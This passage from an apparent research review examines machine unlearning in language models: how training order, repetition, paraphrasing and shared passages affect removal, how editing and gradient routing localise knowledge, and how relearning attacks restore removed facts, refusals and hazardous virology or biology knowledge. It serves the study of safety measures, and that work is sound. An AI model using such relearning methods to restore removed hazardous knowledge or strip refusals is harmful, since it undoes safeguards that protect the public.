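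Refusals were slowest to unlearn when the model had learned them last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The paper mentions only one exception, Qwen 1.5B with SimNPO, but its results contain another, Qwen 14B with SimNPO. The score for that combination was 0.99 when refusals came last, 0.64 when they came second and 0.24 when they came first.

This "recency effect" may arise partly because later training had already weakened the refusals in the other copies. A model's confidence also matters, because gradient ascent initially pushes down the score of a next word predicted at 99% only a tenth as strongly as one predicted at 90%. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that a falling learning rate leaves a model especially well fitted to its last dataset. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because some copies of Llama 1B and 8B started with nearly identical predictions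 and still diverged during unlearning.

The copies that forgot slowly often lost less of their other knowledge. When gradient ascent removed refusals from Llama 1B, the average log-probability of correct answers about the invented authors changed by 0.38 if the model had learned refusals last and by between 1.27 and 2.92 otherwise. This may be because the slow copy changed less overall. However, when Yu and colleagues used a higher learning rate on Qwen 1.5B, the copy that had learned refusals last forgot them most slowly and was the most damaged.

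Four repetitions with Qwen 1.5B gave similar results for the first few steps and more varied results after that. The recency effect also persisted when the learning-rate schedule was changed. It appeared at every learning rate tested in Qwen 1.5B, but only at the higher ones in the Llama model.

### Forgetting one wording or the whole answer

Training order may also affect whether unlearning extends beyond the exact words in the forget set. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two compliant answers worded differently. They trained one copy in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings.

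In four copies, only the targeted wording became less likely, so the model could still readily comply in other words. In the other two, which had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. This is a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that the same method can suppress a phrase in one copy and weaken the underlying behaviour more broadly in another.

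Yu and colleagues argue that an unlearning method often has no access to a model's training history. *Fresh in memory* (2025) suggests that some of this history can be recovered from the model itself. The paper fine-tuned a language model in six stages, then compared the model's average internal activity on material from each stage. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. An unlearning method could perhaps use this to estimate how recently the model learned something.

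### Facts that a model has seen many times

Repetition also makes facts harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small GPT-2 models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. One group of people had ten times as many biographies as another. The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as each person's employer, by training them on questions about one of these groups.

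In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both groups. But when Krishnan and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a biography, its accuracy at filling in the missing detail was about 20 points higher for the frequent group. Larger models also lost the ability to answer the questions, but they could still complete even more of the biographies. When the researchers instead trained models to reply "I don't know", accuracy on the biographies stayed at or above 98% for both groups. This is evidence against the third link, because the models stopped giving the answers but kept nearly all of the knowledge.

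They found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. They compared sets of facts, such as capitals and book authors, whose frequency in that data differed at least a hundredfold. The frequent facts were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped stating them, it could still recognise them as true almost as well as before. This comparison isolates the effect of frequency less well than the biographies do, because the frequent and rare facts in OLMo also concern different things. A famous country's capital, for example, probably has more connections to the model's other knowledge.

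Frequency may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the recency effect. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied NPO to two models that process images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed during the first pass, while older knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. But the fine-tuning knowledge was about invented people and landmarks, while the pretraining knowledge was about real ones, which the models had probably seen far more often. Yu and colleagues' experiment tests recency better because every copy learned the same material.

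Chew and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pretrained knowledge always damages some other knowledge. A model's owner can in principle remove fine-tuned knowledge without damaging pretrained knowledge by restoring the pretrained weights, but this also undoes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

### Paraphrased facts

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the wording of the training text but kept the facts the same. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B on two datasets. Eval-DU+ contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people, and TOFU+ contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained some models on one wording of each fact and others on three paraphrases. In some versions, only the facts to be forgotten or only the facts to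 be retained had paraphrases.

They then used gradient ascent or task vector subtraction to remove some of the facts. To measure the trade-off, they plotted how much retained knowledge survived as the unwanted knowledge fell, relative to the starting level of each, and calculated the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that both fell at the same rate, and 1 would mean that the unwanted facts disappeared without any collateral damage. These are results for gradient ascent on Eval-DU+:

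| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for each fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrases of forgotten facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases of retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrases of all facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mixed passages, removing scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Mixed passages, removing whole people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
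| Passages with one fact per sentence, removing scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Paraphrasing the facts to be forgotten made them harder to remove selectively, while paraphrasing the facts to be kept usually made selective removal easier. Paraphrasing everything helped slightly overall. The same pattern appeared in most of the other experiments, but some effects were tiny. For Llama on TOFU+, paraphrasing the facts to be forgotten lowered the score by 0.01.

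The benefit of paraphrasing everything is also less clear in absolute terms. Before unlearning, Llama gave the correct completions of Eval-DU+ facts an average probability of about 0.47 when trained on single wordings and 0.68 when trained on paraphrases. Once gradient ascent had reduced the probability for the forgotten facts to 0.1, the probability for the retained facts had fallen to 0.16 in the model trained on single wordings and 0.15 in the model trained on paraphrases.

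Training on three paraphrases of a fact also tripled the number of training examples of it, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same. Wu and colleagues did not include a version that repeated a single wording three times. The frequent biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' study also had varied wording, so neither study separates the effect of rewording from that of repetition.

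### Facts that share a passage

In the last three rows of the table, each training passage contained all the facts about one person. When the wording mixed these facts together, removing a few of them damaged the others about as much as the targeted ones. Removal worked better when it targeted everything about chosen people, or when the training passages gave each fact its own sentence.

Wu and colleagues also tried a method that continues to train on the retained facts. For Llama on Eval-DU+, it still scored only 0.56 on the mixed passages with one unlearning text per fact, and 0.52 with three. Gradient overlap could explain these low scores. The overlap can also undo unlearning, as *How Hard Can It Be?* points out, so training on someone's job might restore their forgotten birthplace.

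Wu and colleagues similarly suspect that mixed wording makes a model learn the facts in a correlated way, but they don't test this. The format of the unlearning text may also matter, because it states one fact at a time and so looks more like the passages with separate sentences than the mixed ones. The format doesn't explain why removing whole people was easier, because it didn't change in that comparison.

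They recommend putting information that someone may later want removed in different texts from information that should be kept. This requires guessing what people will ask to remove, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will store the two separately. Some training methods try to enforce that separation directly.

### Whether the training regime could explain these effects

None of these studies measured how lazy or rich the training was, so differences in regime could explain their results. Repetition means more training on a fact, and longer training tends to be richer. Order could also affect the regime, because each stage starts from weights that earlier stages have changed. Some of Graldi and colleagues' image networks became effectively lazy once they had learned useful features. If a language model did the same, it might learn refusals more lazily in the last stage than in the first.

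But if training became lazier with each stage, unlearning should change gradually as refusals moved from first to last. Yu and colleagues instead found no consistent trend across the first three positions and then usually a sharp drop. The important factor seems to be whether any training followed the refusals.

Frequency can also affect unlearning in a purely linear model. Suppose a weight starts at zero and has a target of 1, with a penalty on its size as strong as the loss on one example. Training on n copies of the example takes the weight to n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one copy and 0.91 for ten. With the same step size as before, gradient ascent needs about 18 steps to raise the ten-copy model's error to the one-copy model's starting error. Facts in the same passage can also interfere with each other under a fixed kernel. These effects therefore don't show a difference in regime, but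 they don't rule one out.

The most direct test would compare each fine-tuned model with its linear approximation around the weights from which that stage started. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues made this comparison for RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When they fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a penalty on moving the weights had these effects:

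| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the weights moved | 2.52 | 0.34 |
| Divergence from the linear model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 91.2% |

The weights moved only about a seventh as far, but the divergence fell by only a fifth, so the distance the weights move is a poor substitute for measuring linearity directly.

Yu and colleagues also used LoRA in their main experiments, so a similar comparison should be feasible in their setup. An experimenter could use a penalty to keep every training stage close to linear, check that it had worked, and match the copies' initial confidence in refusing. If refusals learned last were still slower to unlearn, the recency effect could be explained without feature learning. If the difference disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the penalty would also limit how much later stages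 could overwrite earlier refusals.

Some measures of richness take less compute, but they have limitations here. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) measures richness by the increase in a network's "manifold capacity", which reflects how easily its internal activity separates different categories. Capacity is closely related to accuracy, so this measure would be difficult to use when the models being compared also differ in accuracy.

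*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing a network's final-layer features with the smallest set that could produce its outputs. Its measure runs from 0 for the richest training to 1 for the laziest. In a transformer learning modular arithmetic, it fell from 0.51 before grokking to 0.11 afterwards, although training accuracy was 100% both times. However, the measure relies on a network having far fewer outputs than final-layer features. A language model usually has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and only a few thousand final-layer features, so the measure would need adapting, perhaps by considering only a few candidate answers.

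## Whether localising knowledge makes it removable

The second link in the conjecture, that localised storage allows clean removal, doesn't depend on how the knowledge became localised. Researchers can therefore test it in language models without knowing whether training was lazy or rich. Some look for the part of a trained model that stores a fact, then change that part. Others control training so that certain knowledge forms mainly in a part of the model they have chosen, which they can later delete. So far, choosing the part in advance has worked considerably better than searching for it after training.

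### Tracing and editing a fact

Causal tracing is a common way to look for a fact inside a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its internal activations. In this example, it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to its representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
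3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.46, those layers would have a tracing effect of about a half. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry the information needed for the answer.

ROME, an editing method from 2022, uses traces averaged over many facts to choose a layer. It then changes one weight matrix, W, in that layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value, which represents what the model knows about that subject. In simplified form, the edit that replaces this value with a new one, v, is

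W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix maps k to v. For another subject with key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk) times kᵀk′/kᵀk, so the edit leaves that subject's output unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular. The full method also accounts for how keys are usually distributed, which reduces these side effects.

### Where a fact appears and where editing works

Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and the success of editing that layer. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained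 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

This may be partly because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the pattern was similar with three other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

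Hase and colleagues suggest that a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but it does not identify which weights to change.

This is good evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit. It is weaker evidence against the second link, because overriding a fact may leave the original in place, and the editing scores measure only a model's answers immediately after an edit.

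### Lookup and extraction

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also looked at recovery and found that the location of an edit matters a good deal. They divide the recall of a fact into two stages. In lookup, certain layers add information about a subject to the model's representation of it, such as the sport an athlete plays. In extraction, other components use that information to produce an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to select extraction components. Editing those components can change the answer while leaving the sport available inside the model, much as deleting frequencies from the final layer of a modular arithmetic network left the summed angles intact.

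They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then trained each model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the lookup layers, only the output-traced components or only random components, with the same number of trainable parameters in each case.

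The lookup edits carried over much better to a multiple-choice format, where they beat every other choice of components by more than 40% at producing the new answer. Guo and colleagues also ran a relearning attack, retraining each model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy after the causal-tracing edits, while lookup edits left the least trace of it.

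However, a model that had no information about an athlete would pick the right one of three sports about a third of the time. If the 20% is a plain accuracy, the edited model was still biased towards the false answer it had learned, which is different from having no knowledge. The comparison also has no retrained baseline.

The attack was informative only for this task. When Guo and colleagues edited models to say that every player of one sport played golf, all the edited models relearned the original sport easily, because the answers for half of the athletes revealed the answer for the rest. On a more varied set of facts, none of the models recovered anything, whichever components the researchers had edited. The lookup edits remained more effective than the others when the researchers reworded those questions, though.

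The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues agree that editing the components chosen by causal tracing is often no better than updating the whole model. A different kind of localisation, based on the stages of recall, did help, mainly in tests that went beyond the original prompt. This supports the third link as well as the second, because where the edit was made affected how much of the fact remained.

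### Whether edits survive later training

Even a thorough edit is of limited use if fine-tuning the model for another purpose removes it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested this in GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama2. Fine-tuning all the weights destroyed a much larger share of edits than LoRA or a related method, DoRA. The more edits a model contained, the larger the share it lost. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also made some previously failed edits work.

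Edits made with AlphaEdit were vulnerable to later training. This method resembles ROME but restricts each change to directions that the model's other knowledge doesn't use, which should reduce side effects. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* suggests that this restriction also makes the edits fragile. Later training can overwrite those directions without affecting anything else the model does, so nothing in the training prevents it. If so, the edits with the fewest side effects may be among the least durable. But losing an edit doesn't necessarily bring back the old fact, since the model could give a third answer.

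Further training can also change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed set of locations during later training. In its experiments, gradient-based methods were better at identifying components that would still matter after the update.

### How well people can map a finished model

Some components also serve both wanted and unwanted behaviour, and finding them doesn't separate the two. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this by finding one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, then treating each as a set of logical rules. A method has to change both of two neurons if either alone can produce an unwanted answer, but only one of them if the answer needs both.

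A solver then searches for a set of neurons whose removal breaks the forget circuit but spares the retain circuit. When no such set exists, Chen and colleagues label the neurons responsible "conflict neurons" and train them on both datasets at once. In language models with 7 billion parameters, this method removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest than earlier localisation methods. But the need to treat conflict neurons separately shows that locating knowledge precisely doesn't guarantee it can be removed without damaging other knowledge.

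It is still unclear how precise such maps can become. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months, partly because of a growing need to catch and explain misaligned behaviour in current models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is optimistic about detailed maps and proposes the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

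Even if Cammarata is right, understanding individual neurons doesn't always make a behaviour easy to remove. Most neurons in the modular addition networks had one obvious frequency, but dozens of neurons shared each frequency, so deleting a few would have had little effect.

### Choosing the location before training

Gradient routing avoids the search. During ordinary training, each example sends an error signal backwards through the network, and that signal determines how every weight changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the example. The signal passes as usual where the mask is 1 and is blocked where it is 0. The whole network still takes part in predictions.

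To prepare a language model for unlearning, they use three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On selected words in the forget set, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, or even make it negative, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

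They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. They compared gradient routing with data filtering, which here means training from scratch without the labelled forget stories, and with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activations on forget data. As a relearning attack, they retrained each model on 64 forget stories.

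With every forget story labelled, data filtering resisted the attack best. RMU initially reduced performance on the forget set the most, but retraining reversed most of that reduction. After Cloud and colleagues adjusted for gradient routing's generally worse performance, it was only about as robust as RMU. But when some forget stories were unlabelled, gradient routing did better than both other methods, before and after the attack. It also worsened performance on the retain set, and routing more data worsened it further.

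Filtering leaves unlabelled forest stories in the training data, so the model learns from them as usual. Cloud and colleagues propose that gradient routing works better on these stories because of an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict forest words, they also help on unlabelled forest stories. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training pushes it less strongly to learn the same thing.

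They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then retrained it on two virology documents. These are the increases in loss compared with the original model:

| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
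|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General educational text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The deletion by itself harmed general text more than virology, so it wasn't selective. The difference appeared only after the repair, which restored nearly all of the model's general ability but not all of its virology. The remaining effect is real but small, since a loss increase of 0.18 means that the model gave the correct next word about 17% less probability on average. The effect extends well beyond the 20 words, as we would expect from absorption.

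### Biology in one attention head and 64 neurons

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues block the error signal at a layer's output, which also changes what earlier layers learn and still lets forget data update some of the weights that should be protected. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and then discard the ones they don't want. They divide the weights into a small forget part and a much larger retain part, and treat each example according to its label:

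| Example | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | All | Forget part |
| Labelled as retain data | Retain part | Retain part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the forget part to zero.

The test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the forget part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. Two comparison models were trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

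Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but on related subjects it scored between the two filtered models. The model did slightly worse on general topics than one trained on everything, a drop about as large as 5% less training would cause.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they matched the unfiltered model's biology loss:

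| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

This is strong evidence that masking removed more than RMU did. The filtered models also serve as retrained baselines, and the masked model relearned about as slowly as they did. Its small lead over the weakly filtered model is less meaningful. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, at the masked model's level of general performance, the masked model's recovery eventually followed the same path as the weakly filtered model's.

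They measured absorption in a smaller model, with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

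Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny, and Shilov and colleagues measured loss instead of testing whether the models could do anything dangerous.

### Modules and larger models

Later work uses models of more realistic size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, so that a developer can switch each subject on or off in the finished model. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and code, plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module had close to the same effect as training without that subject. The model then resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject about as well as a model trained without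 it, and substantially better than one that had undergone ordinary unlearning.

The match with data filtering held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind a model trained on all the data. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million for full recovery. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partly under a longer attack.

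Performance here means the share of ordinary training that would produce the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, performance on one topic was 0.61 after removal, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model, and general performance was 0.94, compared with 0.96. The score on the removed topic stayed this high because stories on other topics teach most of what a model needs to predict these ones, and routing can't remove what the model would have learned from them anyway.

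*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to pretrained models. It freezes the original weights and routes new learning into added components called adapters. The models have 8 billion parameters in the reinforcement learning experiments and 32 billion in the supervised fine-tuning experiments. Deleting an adapter leaves the frozen weights unchanged, as does deleting the separate user weights in Golatkar and colleagues' classifier. Because the original weights stay frozen, the method can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

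### Separating knowledge without naming it

All of these methods require someone to decide before or during training what a developer might later want to remove. That is feasible for virology but not for personal data, because nobody knows in advance who will ask for deletion. *Learn to be Unlearned* describes a more general approach called clustered gradient routing, which groups the training data by meaning and divides the model's weights into blocks. A small router then selects which block receives the main update from each group, though the whole model is still used for every prediction.

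When a deletion request arrives, an ordinary unlearning method changes only the block that contains the relevant information. The block also holds other material from the same group, so the method can't delete the whole block. On TOFU and another standard benchmark, MUSE, the models kept more of their general ability than with existing unlearning methods, while forgetting and privacy risk were about the same. The smaller loss of ability supports the second link but gives no reason to expect slower relearning.

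*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the second link in a similar way, by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. All three algorithms achieved a better trade-off between forgetting and retention in models where the forgotten and retained knowledge shared less structure.

### Unlearning when the location is known

Methods that search a finished model for a piece of knowledge may fail to remove it because they look in the wrong place, or because knowing the place doesn't help. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) can tell these explanations apart because they chose which weights would learn the facts. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups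 and allowed each group's details to update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text updated all the weights. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

Each unlearning method's score is the chance that it changed a random weight from the forget groups more than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means that the method's changes were no larger in the forget groups than elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it was very good at suppressing the answers. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which are supposed to find the right components first, scored no higher.

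Boglioni and colleagues also tested an "oracle", a simple method that receives the true list of weights and may change only those. It scored 0.915, as expected, because the score measures the advantage they gave it. More importantly, it suppressed the email addresses about as well as SimNPO and damaged general ability less. When they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person, the one treated with the oracle leaked the fewest email addresses.

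The result varied by type of data. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location isn't the only difference between them. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that knowing where knowledge is stored can make removal cleaner and more durable.

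It also suggests a change to the second link. Separation from other knowledge may matter more than compactness, as the low overlap between memorised examples also suggested. The forget groups' weights were 15% of the eligible ones and were scattered at random through nearly every layer, so the storage was about as diffuse as it could be by neuron or by layer. The oracle still succeeded because the forgotten and retained people used separate weights and it had the locations of both sets.

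### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Finding a component that matters for a behaviour doesn't show that other components can't also produce it. Suppose layers 5 and 17 of a model can each supply an athlete's sport. Tracing might show a larger effect at layer 17, and changing that layer might be enough to change the model's answers to the test prompts. But layer 5 could still supply the sport, so the model could give the original answer again if the question were reworded or after a little fine-tuning.

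Routing limits where the behaviour can form. Shilov and colleagues' method leaves out the forget part when training on data labelled retain, and doesn't update the retain part when training on data labelled forget. If every label were correct and the two parts shared no other weights, the retain part would learn exactly what it would have learned without the forget set. Setting the forget part to zero would then give the same model as retraining without that set, in both the lazy and rich regimes.

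In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. Shilov and colleagues left 90% of the non-biology text unlabelled, and this text trained both parts. Roland and colleagues let sensitive data update the shared weights about half the time, because this makes the model better at those subjects when their modules are on. The experiments are still a fairer test of removal than most searches of a finished model, because any knowledge that survives must have entered through a known route.

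## What predicts whether removed knowledge returns

Gradient routing has to begin before a model learns the material, so the owners of existing models have to remove knowledge after training instead. The amount of removed knowledge that returns with further training varies widely. The clearest evidence about why comes from small image classifiers, because it is practical to retrain them without the forget set.

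### Forgotten images that return

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a range of methods to unlearn 500 unusual images of aeroplanes. They then briefly trained each unlearned network on only the retained images. For several methods, including SCRUB and random labels, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A network retrained from scratch without those aeroplanes began at just under 50% and stayed there, so the retained images alone can't have taught the unlearned networks to recognise them.

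The contrast was sharper when the 500 unusual images came from all ten classes. Learning some unusual images doesn't help much with others, so even when the attack included 100 of the forgotten images, the retrained network's accuracy on the other 400 remained very low. Many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100% on those 400.

Typical images showed no such gap, because the retrained network classified almost all of them correctly without having been trained on them. Randomly chosen images gave much the same result, since most images are typical. An evaluation that uses a randomly chosen forget set could therefore miss the problem.

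Replacing the retained images with new ones from the same classes weakened the attack somewhat, so part of the recovery seems to depend on reusing the original network's training data.

### Distance and connectivity

Siddiqui and colleagues found two measurements that help predict which networks will recover removed knowledge. One is the distance between the weights before and after unlearning. Unlearning with SCRUB or random labels moved the weights only a little and was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay moved them further and was harder to reverse.

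The other measurement is linear mode connectivity, which describes what happens on a straight line between the two networks:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_P + tθ_U

Two networks can be compared by moving every weight in a straight line from its value in the original network (t = 0) to its value in the unlearned one (t = 1) and measuring accuracy along the way. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two. The networks are linearly connected if accuracy stays high along the whole path, and there is a barrier between them if it collapses in the middle. The researchers found a barrier between the original and retrained networks, but none between the original and the one unlearned with SCRUB.

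Methods were then designed to increase the network's distance from its original weights or to create a barrier between the two. Adding random noise to every weight and repairing the network on the retain set made it much more resistant to the removed knowledge returning, as did directly rewarding distance from the original weights. A method that created a barrier without moving the weights far helped less, so distance seems to be the better predictor. But the most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy, so gaining some of that resistance may have damaged them more generally.

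Distance can't be the underlying cause. If someone reorders the neurons in a hidden layer and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the weights end up far from where they started, and averaging them with the originals would mix unrelated neurons and probably create a barrier. Yet the network computes the same function and would respond to further training in the same way. Distance helps predict whether knowledge returns only because real unlearning methods don't reorder neurons like this, and the large changes they make usually destroy something.

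A large change to the weights isn't always necessary either. In a model that is linear in its weights, deleting a few examples exactly may require only a small step, and the result still matches retraining. The unlearned model needs to end up equivalent to the retrained one, which in these classifiers happened to be far from the original.

Both measurements compare the original network with the unlearned one, and neither measures how lazy or rich the original training was. All the networks of a given type also had the same training procedure, so differences in their original regime can't explain why some recovered and others didn't. Small movement is characteristic of lazy training, so distance gives some evidence of the removal run's regime, but it isn't a reliable measure of it.

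### Recovering facts that the attack doesn't contain

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model, so they need another way to tell recovery from new learning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the dates of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If it answers correctly, the answers must have survived in its weights.

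The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scores 64% and the unlearned model scores 57%, the recovery rate is 89%. The rate doesn't fall to zero even when none of the removed knowledge survives, because each question has four possible answers and a model that only guessed would score 25%. In this example, that would be a recovery rate of 39%.

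Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% whenever the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other subjects. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the historical dates, so severe collateral damage doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

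They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also recovered information that was absent from the attack data. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn text about Harry Potter, then trained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it began to answer with her name again. In a similar test on TOFU's invented authors, training on material that left out a particular book title restored that title more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. More unlearning made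 the titles harder to recover.

Their results on hazardous knowledge are harder to interpret. On a ten-point scale of answer quality, Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after gradient ascent, and then 5.2 after further training on general public information. The new text didn't contain the answers, but there was no retrained model to show how well such a model could answer from general knowledge alone.

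### How the model first learned the facts

Deeb and Roger applied the same three methods to facts the model had learned at different stages. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on randomly generated birthdays, unlearned them and ran the usual attack. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of them.

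This is one of the few comparisons that hold the removal method fixed and change how the model acquired the knowledge. The result would make sense if fine-tuning were lazier than pretraining, since a small, nearly linear change should be easier to undo. Deeb and Roger similarly suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, but they didn't measure the training regime. The two kinds of fact also differed in other ways. Major historical events had probably appeared in the pretraining data many times and in many wordings, whereas the birthdays appeared only in one short training run.

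This result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that models are slowest to unlearn refusals they learned last, because Yu and colleagues measured how quickly a behaviour disappears and Deeb and Roger measured whether it returns. Recently learned material could take longer to suppress and still be easier to remove for good.

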